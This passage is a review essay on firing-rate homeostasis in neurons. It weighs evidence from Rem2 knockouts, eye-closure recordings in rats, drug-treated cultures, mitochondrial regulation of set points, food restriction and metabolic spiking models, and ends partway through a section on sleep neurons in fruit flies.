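Moore, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits*, looked for signs that single neurons in mice regulate their own activity. Rem2 is a protein that responds to the calcium entering an active neuron. The researchers injected a dilute virus that deleted the Rem2 gene from a few dozen cells in the visual cortex and left the surrounding circuit almost untouched.

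Four days later, the neurons without Rem2 fired more spikes in response to the same injected current, while their miniature synaptic currents were normal. After eight or nine days, Moore and colleagues recorded spontaneous firing in slices of the cortex. Neurons without Rem2 fired more than three times as often as control neurons, averaging 0.52 Hz compared with 0.154 Hz. Their miniature currents did not become less frequent until 10 to 12 days, when the frequency was down by about a third.

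Excitability rose before the synapses changed, and it rose in scattered cells whose neighbours still had the gene, so the cause must lie within the affected neurons. Moore and colleagues had already found that Rem2 influences which ion channels a neuron makes.

This is good evidence that a molecule inside a neuron helps determine how readily that neuron fires, but weaker evidence that the neuron has a set point. If Rem2 simply limited excitability, removing it would raise the firing rate, just as removing a sensor would. Moore and colleagues favour the idea that Rem2 restrains neurons when activity is high, and only suggest that it may help to establish a set point. In mice that lacked Rem2, closing one eye for two days still lowered the neurons' excitability, so other pathways must also regulate excitability.

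An intact controller should have begun to bring the raised firing rate in those cells back down, yet after more than a week the rate was three times normal. Either Rem2 is part of the controller, or the controller is slower or less exact than the calcium models assume.

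## Rats with one eye closed and the return of firing rates

Unlike the neurons without Rem2, ordinary neurons in the visual cortex recover from a disturbance within days, even in an awake, moving animal. Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013) gave one of the first demonstrations of this in *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents*. They closed one eye of young rats and recorded from the visual cortex on both sides of the brain for several hours a day over nine days. Part of the visual cortex on each side receives input only from the opposite eye, so closing one eye deprives that part in one hemisphere and leaves the other hemisphere as a control.

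Firing in the deprived cortex fell over the first two days, then returned to baseline over the next two to three. The eye stayed closed throughout, so restored vision can't explain the recovery. Miniature excitatory currents, measured in brain slices, also fell and then rose. Cells that were probably inhibitory followed a different time course from the excitatory ones.

Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, found that neurons kept firing at their usual rates for a while after the eye closed, then dropped to lower rates over 6 to 12 hours. Most of the drop came 12 to 24 hours after closure in some neurons and 36 to 48 hours after in others. The loss of light alone therefore does not explain the initial fall, which they attribute mainly to long-term depression, a Hebbian weakening of synapses. If they are right, homeostasis in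 these rats was correcting the effects of a learning rule, as theorists had proposed it does.

### Following the same neurons for days

The average firing rate could return to baseline even if individual neurons ended up at new rates. To test whether each neuron returned to its own earlier rate, Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) followed single neurons for nine days, counting only those they could detect at least 80% of the time. These neurons fired less after the eye was closed, then returned during active waking to what they call a precise, "cell-autonomous" set point.

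Torrado Pacheco and colleagues tested whether firing rates also come back down after a rise. They recorded for up to 11 days and reopened the eye on the fifth day of closure, when firing had already recovered. On the second day after reopening, the neurons' firing rate was on average 114% higher than just before the eye was reopened. By the fourth day it was only 2% higher, compared with 10% in the control hemisphere.

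A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which most Hebbian strengthening requires, prevented the overshoot when the rats received it as the eye was reopened. When they received it a day later, firing still came back down. The overshoot therefore depended on new plasticity as well as on more light, and the later fall in firing depended on some other process. Synaptic scaling probably contributed, since miniature currents shrank by a nearly uniform factor, from 11.56 to 10.51 pA. But that is only a 9% reduction, and the firing rate roughly halved, so either firing depends steeply on synaptic strength or something else helped.

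It is harder to establish whether each neuron returned to its own rate, because the mean can recover even if individual rates do not. For example, two neurons might fire at 2 and 8 Hz, a mean of 5 Hz, and rise to 6 and 12 Hz when the eye is reopened. If each neuron corrects itself, they go back to 2 and 8 Hz. If a shared signal turns both down by the same factor until the mean is 5 Hz again, they end at about 3.3 and 6.7 Hz. The first neuron is then 67% above its old rate and the second 17% below, so the average percentage change is +25%. If the two had swapped rates, the average change would be more than +110%.

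The observed 2% is close to what individual set points predict, and Torrado Pacheco and colleagues reached the same conclusion by resampling their data. The disturbance was also uneven, as the example requires, because the firing rates of slow neurons had risen proportionally more than those of fast ones. But the p-value for that pattern implies a sample of only about 35 neurons, and the 2% is uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. The data make a thorough reshuffling of rates unlikely, but a moderate drift is harder to rule out.

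### A steady mean from unsteady cells

In cultures of mouse hippocampal neurons, the mean firing rate recovered, but most cells did not return to their own original rates. For *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks*, Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues (2015) grew the neurons on grids of 59 electrodes and added baclofen, a drug that makes synapses release less transmitter. In five cultures with 314 recorded neurons, the mean firing rate dropped to 1.2% of baseline, then rose to 57% after one day and 103% after two.

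The drug was still working at that point. When Slomowitz and colleagues washed it out, firing jumped to about three times the original baseline, much as the model neuron in the worked example overshot when its drive came back.

Only 11% of the neurons had returned to their own baseline, although the distribution of rates across the population was almost the same as before. Results were similar in a second set of 192 neurons, observed with a fluorescent calcium indicator. Slomowitz and colleagues conclude that the network regulates its overall firing while the rates of individual neurons can drift. They see this as a challenge to the idea that each neuron regulates its own firing.

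Only 23% of 490 neurons in cultures that received no drug stayed at their baseline over the same two days, so the 11% is less damaging than it sounds. Yet the untreated neurons' rates before and after had a correlation of 0.8, so a neuron that fired a lot at the start usually still fired a lot at the end. A neuron counted as changed if its rate differed significantly from baseline, and with many hours of recording, a fairly small difference can be statistically significant. A neuron could therefore fail to return by this standard and still be somewhere near its old rate.

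Comparing a neuron's firing rate at only two times also can't show whether the rate is drifting away for good or fluctuating around a fixed level, because both can look identical on day 0 and day 2. Telling them apart takes further measurements, to see whether the difference from day 0 keeps growing. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about the stimuli that neurons prefer, and it applies equally to their firing rates.

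### Cells that stay silent

In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) removed one eye from adult mice and used a calcium indicator to track the same neurons near the surface of the visual cortex, from a day before the operation to three days after. Average activity fell and then recovered over 48 to 72 hours. But only 52% of the previously active excitatory cells recovered, and the rest showed no activity at 72 hours. About 65% of the inhibitory cells fell silent, and the others stayed below their earlier level.

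In control animals with both eyes intact, 32% of excitatory cells were also inactive after the same interval, so losing an eye accounts for about 16 of the 48 percentage points. Each imaging session lasted 15 minutes, and a cell that fires rarely can easily be quiet for that long. Cells were labeled "recovering" if they showed any activity at 72 hours, which is a generous criterion, though on average activity in this group did fall and then rise again.

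Some neurons recovered after the operation, while others fell silent. Before the operation, neurons in each group tended to be active at the same times as others in their group. The two groups did not differ in overall activity or in their preference for lines of a particular orientation. Barnes and colleagues infer that recovery depends on belonging to a subnetwork, a set of cells that excite each other more than they excite their neighbours.

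The synaptic findings support this. The cells had fewer inhibitory synapses, but their excitatory synapses had not strengthened and their intrinsic excitability was normal. The loss of inhibitory synapses occurred both in cells that were active at 72 hours and in cells that were not, so it can't by itself explain why some recovered. A plausible explanation is that reduced inhibition helps every cell, but only cells with enough input from active partners start firing again. This explanation resembles the rescue in the simulation by Lu and colleagues, which also needed active neighbours.

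### Cell, subnetwork or population

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons regulate their firing rates individually or as a group. In abstracts on the seminar site World Wide, Turrigiano (2022) describes neurons in the cortex as having individual set points, while Inna Slutsky (2021), the senior researcher on the baclofen study, says most evidence suggests that the distribution of rates across a circuit is regulated. A stable distribution can't settle the question, because it would also result if every cell kept its own rate. Only tracking the rates of identified cells over time can settle it, and each method of tracking them has a bias.

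Electrodes count spikes directly, but they detect a neuron only when it fires. A cell that fell silent for three of the nine days would probably have failed the 80% criterion and been excluded from the 2016 analysis. So the rats may have had silent cells like those in the mice, and the recordings would have missed them. Calcium imaging can track an inactive cell, but it measures spikes less precisely, and the mice were imaged only in short sessions. Cultures allow long recordings of many cells, but those cells have lost their normal wiring and have no sensory input.

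The animals also differed in age, and removing an eye is harsher than closing it. Given these differences, the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the young visual cortex, neurons that keep firing seem to return close to their own earlier rates. In the adult cortex, some cells don't recover within three days, and whether a cell recovers depends partly on its partners' activity. The cultures show that a population's mean rate can recover even when individual cells return to their own rates much less precisely.

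Even if each neuron returns to its own earlier firing rate, that doesn't show that the regulation is cell-autonomous, meaning that the sensor is inside the cell. If a circuit-wide adjustment happened to reverse the effects of closing the eye at every synapse, each neuron would regain its own rate without tracking it. The cultured neurons that recovered after researchers quieted them one at a time are better evidence for a sensor inside the cell. The same test in a living animal would require quieting one neuron in the cortex and counting its spikes for a week.

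The cell may not even regulate its firing rate. Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, raise the possibility that neurons gain and lose synapses to keep their calcium steady, and that stable activity is a by-product. A cell could then return to its calcium target and still appear to have drifted in its firing rate, like some of O'Leary and colleagues' model neurons.

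### Targets that the eye does not set

Experiments on newborn mice suggest that a neuron's set point in the visual cortex is more than a record of the input it is used to. In *Input-Independent Homeostasis of Developing Thalamocortical Activity*, Riyahi, Phillips and Colonnese (2021) removed both eyes six days after birth, when waves of activity in the retina drive much of the cortex's firing. In the five pups they recorded immediately afterwards, firing dropped by 90% in the upper layers of the cortex and 79% in the deeper ones.

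Within two days, other pups without eyes had the same firing rates as littermates with eyes, and their rates then kept rising as they normally do. In the upper layers of the control animals' cortex, typical rates rose from roughly 0.4 Hz on the ninth day to 7 Hz on the seventeenth, and rates in the eyeless animals were not significantly different overall. If the cortex had a set point for firing rate, that set point rose during this period, even without the retina.

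The pattern of firing was less robust. On day 14 the upper layers were active 77% of the time in control mice but only 36% of the time in eyeless mice. This gap had nearly closed by days 16 and 17. The groups were small, with two to nine animals at each age, so the study could have missed moderate differences in rate. Because Riyahi and colleagues recorded different animals each day and pooled the spikes of many cells, they can't say whether any single neuron recovered.

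They suggest that a genetic programme controls the timing, acting either in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, or in the systems that modulate it. This would explain the rising rates without giving each cortical neuron a rising target of its own. It would less easily explain how firing came back within two days of the operation, so they also infer homeostatic control within the thalamus and cortex. Slutsky gives mitochondria a central role in fixing the level of firing, which is a separate problem.

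### Fly larvae that crawl normally with weak synapses

In fruit fly larvae, homeostatic regulation can change the firing rate instead of restoring it. A larva crawls by contracting its body segments in a wave from tail to head, and its motor neurons drive the muscles through glutamate synapses. Hoagland, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral resilience via dynamic circuit firing homeostasis*, weakened these synapses in four ways. In each of three groups of larvae, they reduced a different protein that the motor neurons need to release glutamate. A fourth group lacked part of the muscle's glutamate receptor.

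All four groups crawled with normal speed and stride. The only consistent deficit was in agility, as the larvae bent their bodies slightly less. When Hoagland and colleagues imaged the synapses in larvae crawling on the spot, each burst of transmission lasted nearly twice as long as usual. The motor neurons were making up for weaker synapses by firing for longer. They had become more excitable, and the neurons that normally inhibit them had become less active.

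The quantity that stayed constant was a property of the movement more than of the individual cell. In one body segment that the researchers examined closely, total transmission to the muscle rose in one group, fell in another and did not change in two, but the muscle contracted by the normal amount in all four groups.

In the larvae with defective receptors, the fault lay in the muscle and the motor neurons' own channels were intact, but the neurons' bursts still lengthened. Information about the weak muscle response must therefore have reached the neurons by some route. Neurons regulating something internal, such as calcium, would not explain this result. A defender of the cell-centred account could use that explanation for one of the three proteins, a calcium channel, because a neuron with fewer of these channels might raise its firing to restore its calcium.

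The larva benefits from this arrangement because it can crawl. Any benefit to the motor neuron is unclear, since longer bursts use more energy and take it further from its usual activity. In the mice that lost an eye, by contrast, firing recovered with no sign that the recovery helped them see. Barnes and colleagues found the recovered activity equally often in light and in darkness. The recovery might keep the cells healthy, or it might keep the circuit ready for other inputs, but measuring firing rates alone can't show which.

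The adjustment also occurs in only one of the two kinds of motor neuron that drive these muscles. Neurons that serve a single muscle lengthen their bursts, but those that serve several muscles do not. Hoagland and colleagues suggest that the first kind provides flexibility and the second constancy. They explain the difference by what the circuit needs, without referring to the state of either kind of cell.

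## Mitochondria and the level of the set point

None of the recovery experiments explains why a network settles at 5 Hz rather than at 2 or 10. Styr, Gonen and colleagues (2019) looked for the answer in mitochondria, the compartments inside a cell that use oxygen to make most of its ATP, the molecule that powers its ion pumps, among other things. In *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*, they identified a mitochondrial enzyme that seems to affect the level of firing without affecting the mechanism that restores it.

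The researchers began with epilepsy, in which networks fire too much. They used a computer model of human metabolism to estimate how fast each chemical reaction was running, based on gene activity in brain tissue from epilepsy patients and from two rat models of the disease. They then simulated deleting metabolic genes one at a time and ranked the genes by how far each deletion moved the reactions back towards a healthy pattern. One of the top candidates was dihydroorotate dehydrogenase (DHODH), an enzyme in the inner membrane of mitochondria. DHODH carries out one step in making pyrimidines, which are building blocks of RNA and DNA, and passes electrons to the chain of proteins that drives ATP production.

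The model does not simulate spikes, so Styr and colleagues tested its ranking by giving cultured hippocampal neurons teriflunomide, a multiple sclerosis drug that blocks DHODH. The mean firing rate fell from 5.43 to 2.46 Hz and stayed low for two days, long enough for similar cultures to recover fully from baclofen. When they washed out the teriflunomide, firing returned to its original level without the overshoot seen after baclofen, so the cells had apparently not compensated for the drug.

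Genetically reducing the amount of DHODH also lowered firing, by about 34%. Teriflunomide then had no significant further effect, so the drug probably acts through this enzyme.

### A new target or a broken controller

The lack of recovery has two possible explanations. Teriflunomide might have disabled the homeostatic machinery, or it might have lowered the level of network activity that the machinery restores.

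In the worked example, where dg/dt = η(r* − r), a second disturbance can distinguish a disabled controller from a lowered set point. Suppose a drug has brought a neuron from 5 Hz down to 2.5 Hz, and has either disabled the controller by setting η to zero or lowered r* to 2.5 Hz. The two cases look the same until the neuron loses half its input and its rate drops to 1.25 Hz. The rate then stays at 1.25 Hz if the controller is disabled, but climbs back to 2.5 Hz if r* was lowered.

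Styr and colleagues therefore added baclofen to cultures that had been treated with teriflunomide for two days. Firing dropped further, then recovered over two days to the new, lower level. To other treated cultures they added TBOA, which slows the removal of glutamate and so increases excitation. Firing rose, then returned to the lower level within about a day. The temporary rise shows that teriflunomide had not simply capped firing.

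A low dose of Bam15, which disrupts mitochondria more crudely by uncoupling their use of oxygen from ATP production, lowered firing by about 42% but also impaired recovery from baclofen. Blocking DHODH changed the level of the set point without impairing recovery, which is good evidence that the level and the recovery depend on partly different processes.

Teriflunomide could have changed the firing rate that the neurons return to even if they store no target rate. Suppose a neuron regulates its calcium concentration to a target of 200 units, and the concentration is 100 + 20r, where r is the firing rate in Hz. The neuron will settle at 5 Hz. If a drug raises the resting concentration from 100 to 150, the neuron will settle at 2.5 Hz with the same calcium target. Teriflunomide did raise resting calcium in the neurons' terminals, but it also reduced the calcium that entered with each spike,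 which by itself would make the neuron settle at a higher rate. Styr and colleagues leave open whether the drug acts on a calcium sensor or on the effectors.

### Why an energy shortage does not explain it

A lack of energy does not explain why neurons with impaired mitochondria fire less. ATP levels at the synapses did not fall after 30 minutes or two days of teriflunomide, and ATP-linked oxygen use did not change. A shortage of pyrimidines does not explain the effect either, because adding pyrimidines did not restore firing. When the researchers blocked inhibition in treated cultures, firing increased 8.3-fold, so the cells were able to fire far more than they had been.

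Spare respiratory capacity fell. This is the difference between the oxygen that mitochondria normally use and the most they can use. If normal use is 100 units and the maximum is 250, the spare capacity is 150. A drug that lowers the maximum to 200 reduces the spare capacity to 100 without changing how much ATP the cell normally makes.

The resting calcium level inside the mitochondria fell by about 60%, but the mitochondria took up more calcium during spikes. The neurons became less excitable within four hours, and after two days their miniature excitatory currents had shrunk from 25.4 to 18.7 pA. If the network had been restoring its old firing rate, those currents should have grown.

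Styr and colleagues suggest that firing less may be a useful response to smaller spare capacity, because it saves energy and helps keep the tissue alive. On that account, the set point would benefit the cells themselves. But the drug changed spare capacity and mitochondrial calcium together, so the experiment can't show which matters. To find out, researchers would have to change spare capacity while holding calcium steady, or the reverse.

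More recent work gives another reason not to equate firing level with fuel supply. Vishwanath, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species*, reduced the amount of Letm1, a protein that exports calcium from mitochondria. After a burst of spikes, calcium left the mitochondria about three times more slowly and kept ATP production faster while it remained. ATP at the synapses averaged 2.64 millimolar (mM), compared with 1.32 mM in normal neurons. The difference disappeared when the researchers blocked spikes with TTX.

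Unlike normal flies, flies with less Letm1 in their memory circuits still remembered a day after a single training session that a smell had been paired with a shock. Mice with less Letm1 also formed better long-term memories. Yet the altered synapses released transmitter normally when stimulated, so doubling their ATP evidently did not make them transmit more.

How mitochondrial calcium could influence firing is still unclear. *Robust activity‐dependent mitochondrial calcium dynamics at the AIS* (2026) reports that the axon initial segment, where spikes begin, can generate them without these calcium changes. This is evidence against an immediate effect at that site, but a slow effect elsewhere remains possible. The review *Mitochondrial Ca2+ Signaling at the Tripartite Synapse* (2026) describes a possible route through the cell body, where mitochondria absorb calcium that would otherwise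 open certain potassium channels. Those channels restrain firing, so by this route alone the stronger uptake under teriflunomide should have increased firing. A complete explanation therefore needs another factor, such as the weaker transmission between cells.

### Fewer seizures in mice

Teriflunomide crosses poorly from the blood into the brain, so Styr and colleagues injected it into the fluid-filled ventricles of mouse brains. The average firing rate in the hippocampus fell from 2.9 to 1.2 Hz. They also gave mice pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes seizures. Generalised convulsions occurred in 57% of untreated mice and 15% of those that had received three days of teriflunomide injections.

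They also tested mice with a mutation that causes Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy that often resists medication. A single injection reduced the abnormal discharges between seizures by a factor of 1.8. Fever can trigger seizures in this condition. After three days of injections, it took a body temperature of 38.59°C to trigger one, compared with 37.05°C in mice given an inactive injection.

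These results matter for epilepsy research, but they are weaker evidence about set points. Any drug that weakens excitatory transmission might prevent seizures. The recordings of firing in living mice lasted only hours and included no second disturbance, so they don't show that the hippocampus would have returned to the lower rate.

### When only the upward correction fails

If the set point is separate from the mechanism that returns firing to it, it should also be possible to damage the mechanism without changing the set point. In *IGF-1 receptor regulates upward firing rate homeostasis via the mitochondrial calcium uniporter*, Katsenelson, Shapira and colleagues (2022) came close to doing this by deleting the receptor for insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a signalling protein involved in growth and ageing, from cultured hippocampal neurons. The neurons' ordinary firing rates and ATP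 levels did not change. But after two days in baclofen, their firing had recovered only about 45%, while firing in normal cultures recovered completely. After TBOA increased firing, the rate came back down as usual.

About 30% of the receptors in the cell body were at mitochondria, close to the mitochondrial calcium uniporter, the channel through which calcium enters. Calcium entered the mitochondria during bursts of spikes but not during single spikes, and less entered per burst in neurons without the receptor. Adding uniporter components to neurons that lacked the receptor restored the calcium signal. Their firing then recovered from baclofen to 93% of baseline, compared with 36% without the added components.

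Katsenelson and colleagues propose that the uniporter is the sensor that triggers recovery. Baclofen lowers overall firing, but after an initial dip the proportion of spikes in bursts rises above normal, and these bursts could provide the signal. The rescue experiment shows that full recovery requires calcium uptake, but a component that merely permits recovery would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't establish that the uptake measures the error. Since firing still came down after TBOA, some other sensor must detect excess activity.

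In normal neurons, baclofen increased miniature currents from 16.2 to 19.4 pA. In neurons without the receptor, the currents were already 18.9 pA before baclofen and barely changed. Part of the failure may be that these synapses could not strengthen much further, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons also failed to become more excitable.

### Hungry mice with normal firing rates

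If neurons set their firing rate by the energy available, a food shortage should lower that rate. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they weighed 15% less. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording to separate the effects of long-term scarcity from those of immediate hunger.

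While the mice watched films of natural scenes, neurons in their visual cortex fired at the same average rate as those of well-fed mice, but the excitatory currents behind those spikes were 29% smaller, which reduced their estimated ATP use by the same proportion. Such currents account for about 57% of the energy that the brain's grey matter uses for electrical signalling, so the reduction would save about a sixth of that energy. ATP imaging in the cortex confirmed that the restricted mice used ATP more slowly.

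The currents shrank because each AMPA receptor channel let less current through. The cells compensated by raising their input resistance by 22%, so that a given current changed their voltage more, and by moving their resting voltage 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spike threshold. These changes kept the firing rate normal, but they also magnified random voltage fluctuations and let more of them trigger spikes. A neuron that responds best to vertical lines, for example, would now fire more often for tilted ones. The range of orientations the neurons responded to became 32% broader.

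The loss of precision made the restricted mice worse at telling similar orientations apart. In a water maze, mice had to swim towards a striped pattern with a particular orientation to find a platform. The restricted mice did as well as the others when the wrong pattern differed by 10 degrees, but significantly worse when it differed by 7.5 degrees.

The trigger seems to be a fall in leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Leptin fell in the restricted mice, and ten days of leptin supplements restored the precision of their visual neurons while their food was still restricted. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated the test in females, whose food they had to cut more severely to produce the same weight loss. Leptin fell by 72% in males but by only 28% in females, and the fall in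 females was not statistically significant. The females' energy use and visual precision did not decline significantly either, though a small decline is possible.

Neurons in the hungry males kept their firing rate but used less energy to produce it. This fits firing rate homeostasis, but Padamsey and colleagues did not disturb the firing rate to see whether it would return. Low leptin might cause both the smaller currents and the greater excitability, without any feedback from firing. In either case, the signal comes from the body's fat reserves, not the neuron's own energy state.

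### How far the set point is metabolic

The set point could be called metabolic in two senses. Molecules involved in metabolism could help determine it, and the DHODH experiments support this well for cultured hippocampal networks. Neurons could also adjust their firing to the energy available to them, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the cultures, the set point fell without a fall in ATP, and in the hungry mice, firing stayed the same while energy use fell. The idea that a neuron's energy state can trigger individual spikes needs separate evidence.

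NMDA receptors also influence the set point. In *NMDA receptors regulate the firing rate set point of hippocampal circuits*, Ruggiero, Heim and colleagues lowered the firing rates of cultured networks by continuously blocking these receptors. Tel Aviv University's *How Does the Brain Keep Calm?* attributes the effect to a signalling pathway, including BDNF, that calcium activates when the receptors open. One would expect several such influences if the set point depends on reaction rates, as it does in O'Leary and colleagues' model.

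The cultures can't show whether each neuron has its own metabolic set point, because the electrodes picked up several neighbouring cells at a time and the key test measured the network's average firing rate. The drug also reached every cell in the dish, including any glia, so the relevant mitochondria may not be in the neurons whose firing changed.

They also cannot show what happens when fuel is scarce. Styr and colleagues grew their neurons in a medium supplemented with 32.7 mM glucose, while Vishwanath and colleagues give 1.2 mM as a normal concentration in the hippocampus. A neuron in more than 25 times the usual glucose concentration may not need to adjust its firing to save energy, even if it would in a living brain.

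## Spikes that may protect the cell that fires them

Too much energy could also be a problem for a neuron. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose that neurons sometimes fire to use up a surplus. Neurons fire without any apparent input in sleeping animals, brain slices, cultures and even organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. This is puzzling because spikes use energy, which a neuron without input should save by staying silent. Chintaluri and Vogels think that some of these are metabolic spikes, triggered by the cell's energy state, and that they protect the cell from toxic by-products of its mitochondria.

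In this theory firing is an effector, and the regulated quantity is the chemistry of the mitochondria, not the firing rate.

### Why low demand could be dangerous

Mitochondria pass electrons from broken-down food along a chain of proteins to oxygen. The moving electrons power pumps that push protons across the mitochondrion's inner membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme called ATP synthase, which uses the flow to turn ADP, the spent form of ATP, back into ATP. Some electrons escape the chain and react with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species (ROS). Small amounts of ROS act as signals inside the cell, but large amounts damage it.

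When a neuron uses ATP quickly, its proton gradient and ATP level are both low, and many electrons pass along the chain, so more of them escape. Electrons also escape when the neuron uses little ATP. ADP becomes scarce, so ATP synthase nearly stalls. Few protons flow back, the gradient builds up, and electrons linger in the chain and leak out. ROS are therefore lowest at some intermediate rate of ATP use.

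In Chintaluri and Vogels' model of a mitochondrion, ROS settle at

ROS = [A × P / f₁ + (1 − A)(1 − P) / f₂]³

where A is the ATP level and P the proton gradient, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and f₁ and f₂ determine how much each route contributes. If both constants are 1, then A = P = 0.5 gives (0.25 + 0.25)³ = 0.125. Raising both to 0.9 gives (0.81 + 0.01)³, or about 0.55, and so does lowering both to 0.1.

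Skeletal muscle cells can store surplus fuel as glycogen or fat, or take in less glucose, but neurons keep no known long-term reserves and regulate their glucose less tightly. Processing input may use up to 80% of a neuron's ATP, so demand falls steeply when input stops. The theory assumes that ATP synthase is the slowest step in a neuron's ATP production. This would keep the proton gradient full, so that production could rise at once when input arrived. If an earlier step were the slowest, fewer electrons would build up in the electron transport chain when demand fell, and the neuron would have less need of protection.

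### One cycle of the model

A high ROS level alone doesn't indicate whether the neuron should fire more or less, because ROS rise at both extremes. The model therefore uses a "metabolic signal":

MS = ROS × (ATP − ATP*)

ATP* is the level at which ROS are lowest. The signal is positive when ATP is in surplus and negative when it is short, and it stays near zero when ROS are low. When the signal is above an upper threshold, the model neuron fires without any input. When it is below a lower threshold, the neuron can't fire even if it receives synaptic input that would normally make it fire. Between the two thresholds, the neuron responds to input as usual.

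Suppose ATP* is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.2 and −0.2. The neuron's input stops, and its ATP and proton gradient climb to 0.9. The signal is then 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, above the upper threshold, so the neuron fires. The spike lets sodium in and potassium out, and the pumps that reverse this use ATP. If ATP falls to 0.7, the signal drops immediately to 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 and firing stops. The new supply of ADP restarts ATP synthase, electrons move along the chain again, and ROS fall. If the input is still absent, ATP climbs back and the cycle repeats.

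The amount of energy a spike uses affects the pattern of firing. ROS take time to clear, so a spike that uses little energy, lowering ATP only to 0.88, leaves the signal at about 0.21, still above the threshold. The neuron fires again, producing a burst. By varying how much energy the cell uses for each spike and between spikes, Chintaluri and Vogels produce neurons that are silent, fire regularly, burst or fire continuously.

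This is on-off control, with no running total of past errors. A real neuron would need ion channels that respond to its energy state. Some do, such as certain potassium channels that open when ATP is low and quiet the cell. Chintaluri and Vogels list more than 15 ways in which metabolism could influence channels, but they don't show that any of them implements the two thresholds.

### Activity without input, and a simpler model

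They also gave a version of the mechanism to 10,000 simulated neurons, each receiving connections from a random 2% of the network. While the network had external input, its high energy use produced a current that restrained firing. When they switched the input off, activity collapsed. ATP then built up until a few neurons fired, and these set off their neighbours until the whole network was active. These avalanches continued indefinitely, and their durations followed a power law, as they do in spontaneous activity in brain tissue.

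The simulation shows that metabolic spikes could keep a network active without the outside input that earlier models of this kind needed. It is weak evidence that they do so in the brain, because other mechanisms can also produce power laws. Similarly, the single-cell model allows a neuron to be silent, bursting or continuously active, so observing any of these patterns does little to test the theory.

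Öner and Denktaş (2025), in *Metaboplasticity*, take a simpler approach and use temperature to represent metabolic rate. They simulated 5,000 neurons at 20, 27 and 34°C, corresponding to low, normal and high rates. The excitatory synapses followed a Hebbian rule that strengthens a connection when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one. In the model, a rise of 10°C doubles the speed of membrane and synaptic processes and makes each learning step 1.5 times as large. These processes therefore ran about 1.6 times as fast at 34°C as at 27°C.

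The cool networks fired at about 4.75 to 5 Hz. The warm ones fired at more than 6.25 Hz, with synchronised bursts that Öner and Denktaş compare to seizures. Average synaptic strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended at 0.202 in the cool networks, 0.205 in the middle ones and 0.215 in the warm ones. Öner and Denktaş argue that physical properties kept the middle networks stable, without any added homeostatic rule. But each run lasted only 30 seconds, synaptic strengths in the middle networks were still rising steadily, and the model imposed hard limits on those strengths.

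The paper's subtitle refers to "reciprocal regulation" of activity and energy, but the model only lets temperature affect activity, not the reverse. Temperature is fixed throughout each run, so a neuron that fires more doesn't use up anything. The model also leaves out ATP and ROS. Öner and Denktaş acknowledge that temperature is not the same as energy supply and limit their interpretation accordingly. Oddly, the model represents fever as 34°C, which is below normal human body temperature. The model may help explain how warming affects a network that learns, but it can't show whether neurons fire to regulate their energy.

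### Sleep neurons in the fruit fly

The best experimental evidence comes from about two dozen neurons in the fruit fly brain that project to a region called the dorsal fan-shaped body. According to *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep*, these cells become more active as the need for sleep grows, and artificially activating them can put a fly to sleep. Some researchers dispute this because they failed to induce sleep that way. Hasenhuetl, Sarnataro and colleagues (2026), in *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure*, attribute this failure to the use of a heat-sensitive channel, which kept the neurons' voltage raised continuously. Pulses of light that imitated the cells' natural bursts did induce sleep.

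*A Potassium Channel β Subunit Couples Mitochondrial Electron Transport to Sleep* (Kempf, Song and colleagues, 2019) connects the firing of these neurons to ROS. The neurons have a potassium channel called Shaker, whose Hyperkinetic subunit holds a molecule of NADPH. After sleep loss, ROS from the mitochondria cause the NADPH to oxidise to NADP⁺, and the channel then closes more slowly. The extra potassium current resets the voltage faster after each spike, so the next spike can come sooner, although more potassium current might be expected to quiet the cell. *Sleep, ageing and the fires of life*, from the Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour, reports that a flash of light that changed the state of the NADPH put flies to sleep.

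Chintaluri and Vogels based one of their models on this work. When they slowed the closing of the channel in a simulated neuron, the same injected current produced more spikes, as in the experiments. But this model only shows ROS making the neuron more responsive to a current, not starting spikes by themselves. The change in the fly also takes hours, much longer than the cycle in their network model.

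Rorsman, Müller and colleagues (2025) found, in *Sleep pressure accumulates in a voltage-gated lipid peroxidation memory*, that ROS deep inside the cell affect a channel at its surface by breaking down unsaturated fats in the cell's membranes. Fragments of these fats react with the NADPH on Hyperkinetic, and the resulting NADP⁺ remains locked in place, as a record of recent damage, until the membrane voltage rises. Firing raises the voltage and so erases the record. In one experiment, nine minutes of blue light lengthened the two time constants of the channel's closing from 5.8 to 8.2 milliseconds and from 35 to 59 milliseconds. Both stayed raised for 20 minutes while the researchers held the cell at a low voltage.

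Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, tested whether the ROS come from an energy surplus. After a night without sleep, ATP was about 1.2 times as high as at rest in the sleep neurons but not in a comparison group of smell neurons. ATP in the sleep neurons rose when a burst of heat roused the fly and inhibited them, and it fell when the researchers stimulated them. Three interventions in these cells' mitochondria then changed how much the flies slept:

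- An enzyme from a sea squirt, called alternative oxidase, gave surplus electrons a harmless route to oxygen. The flies slept less.
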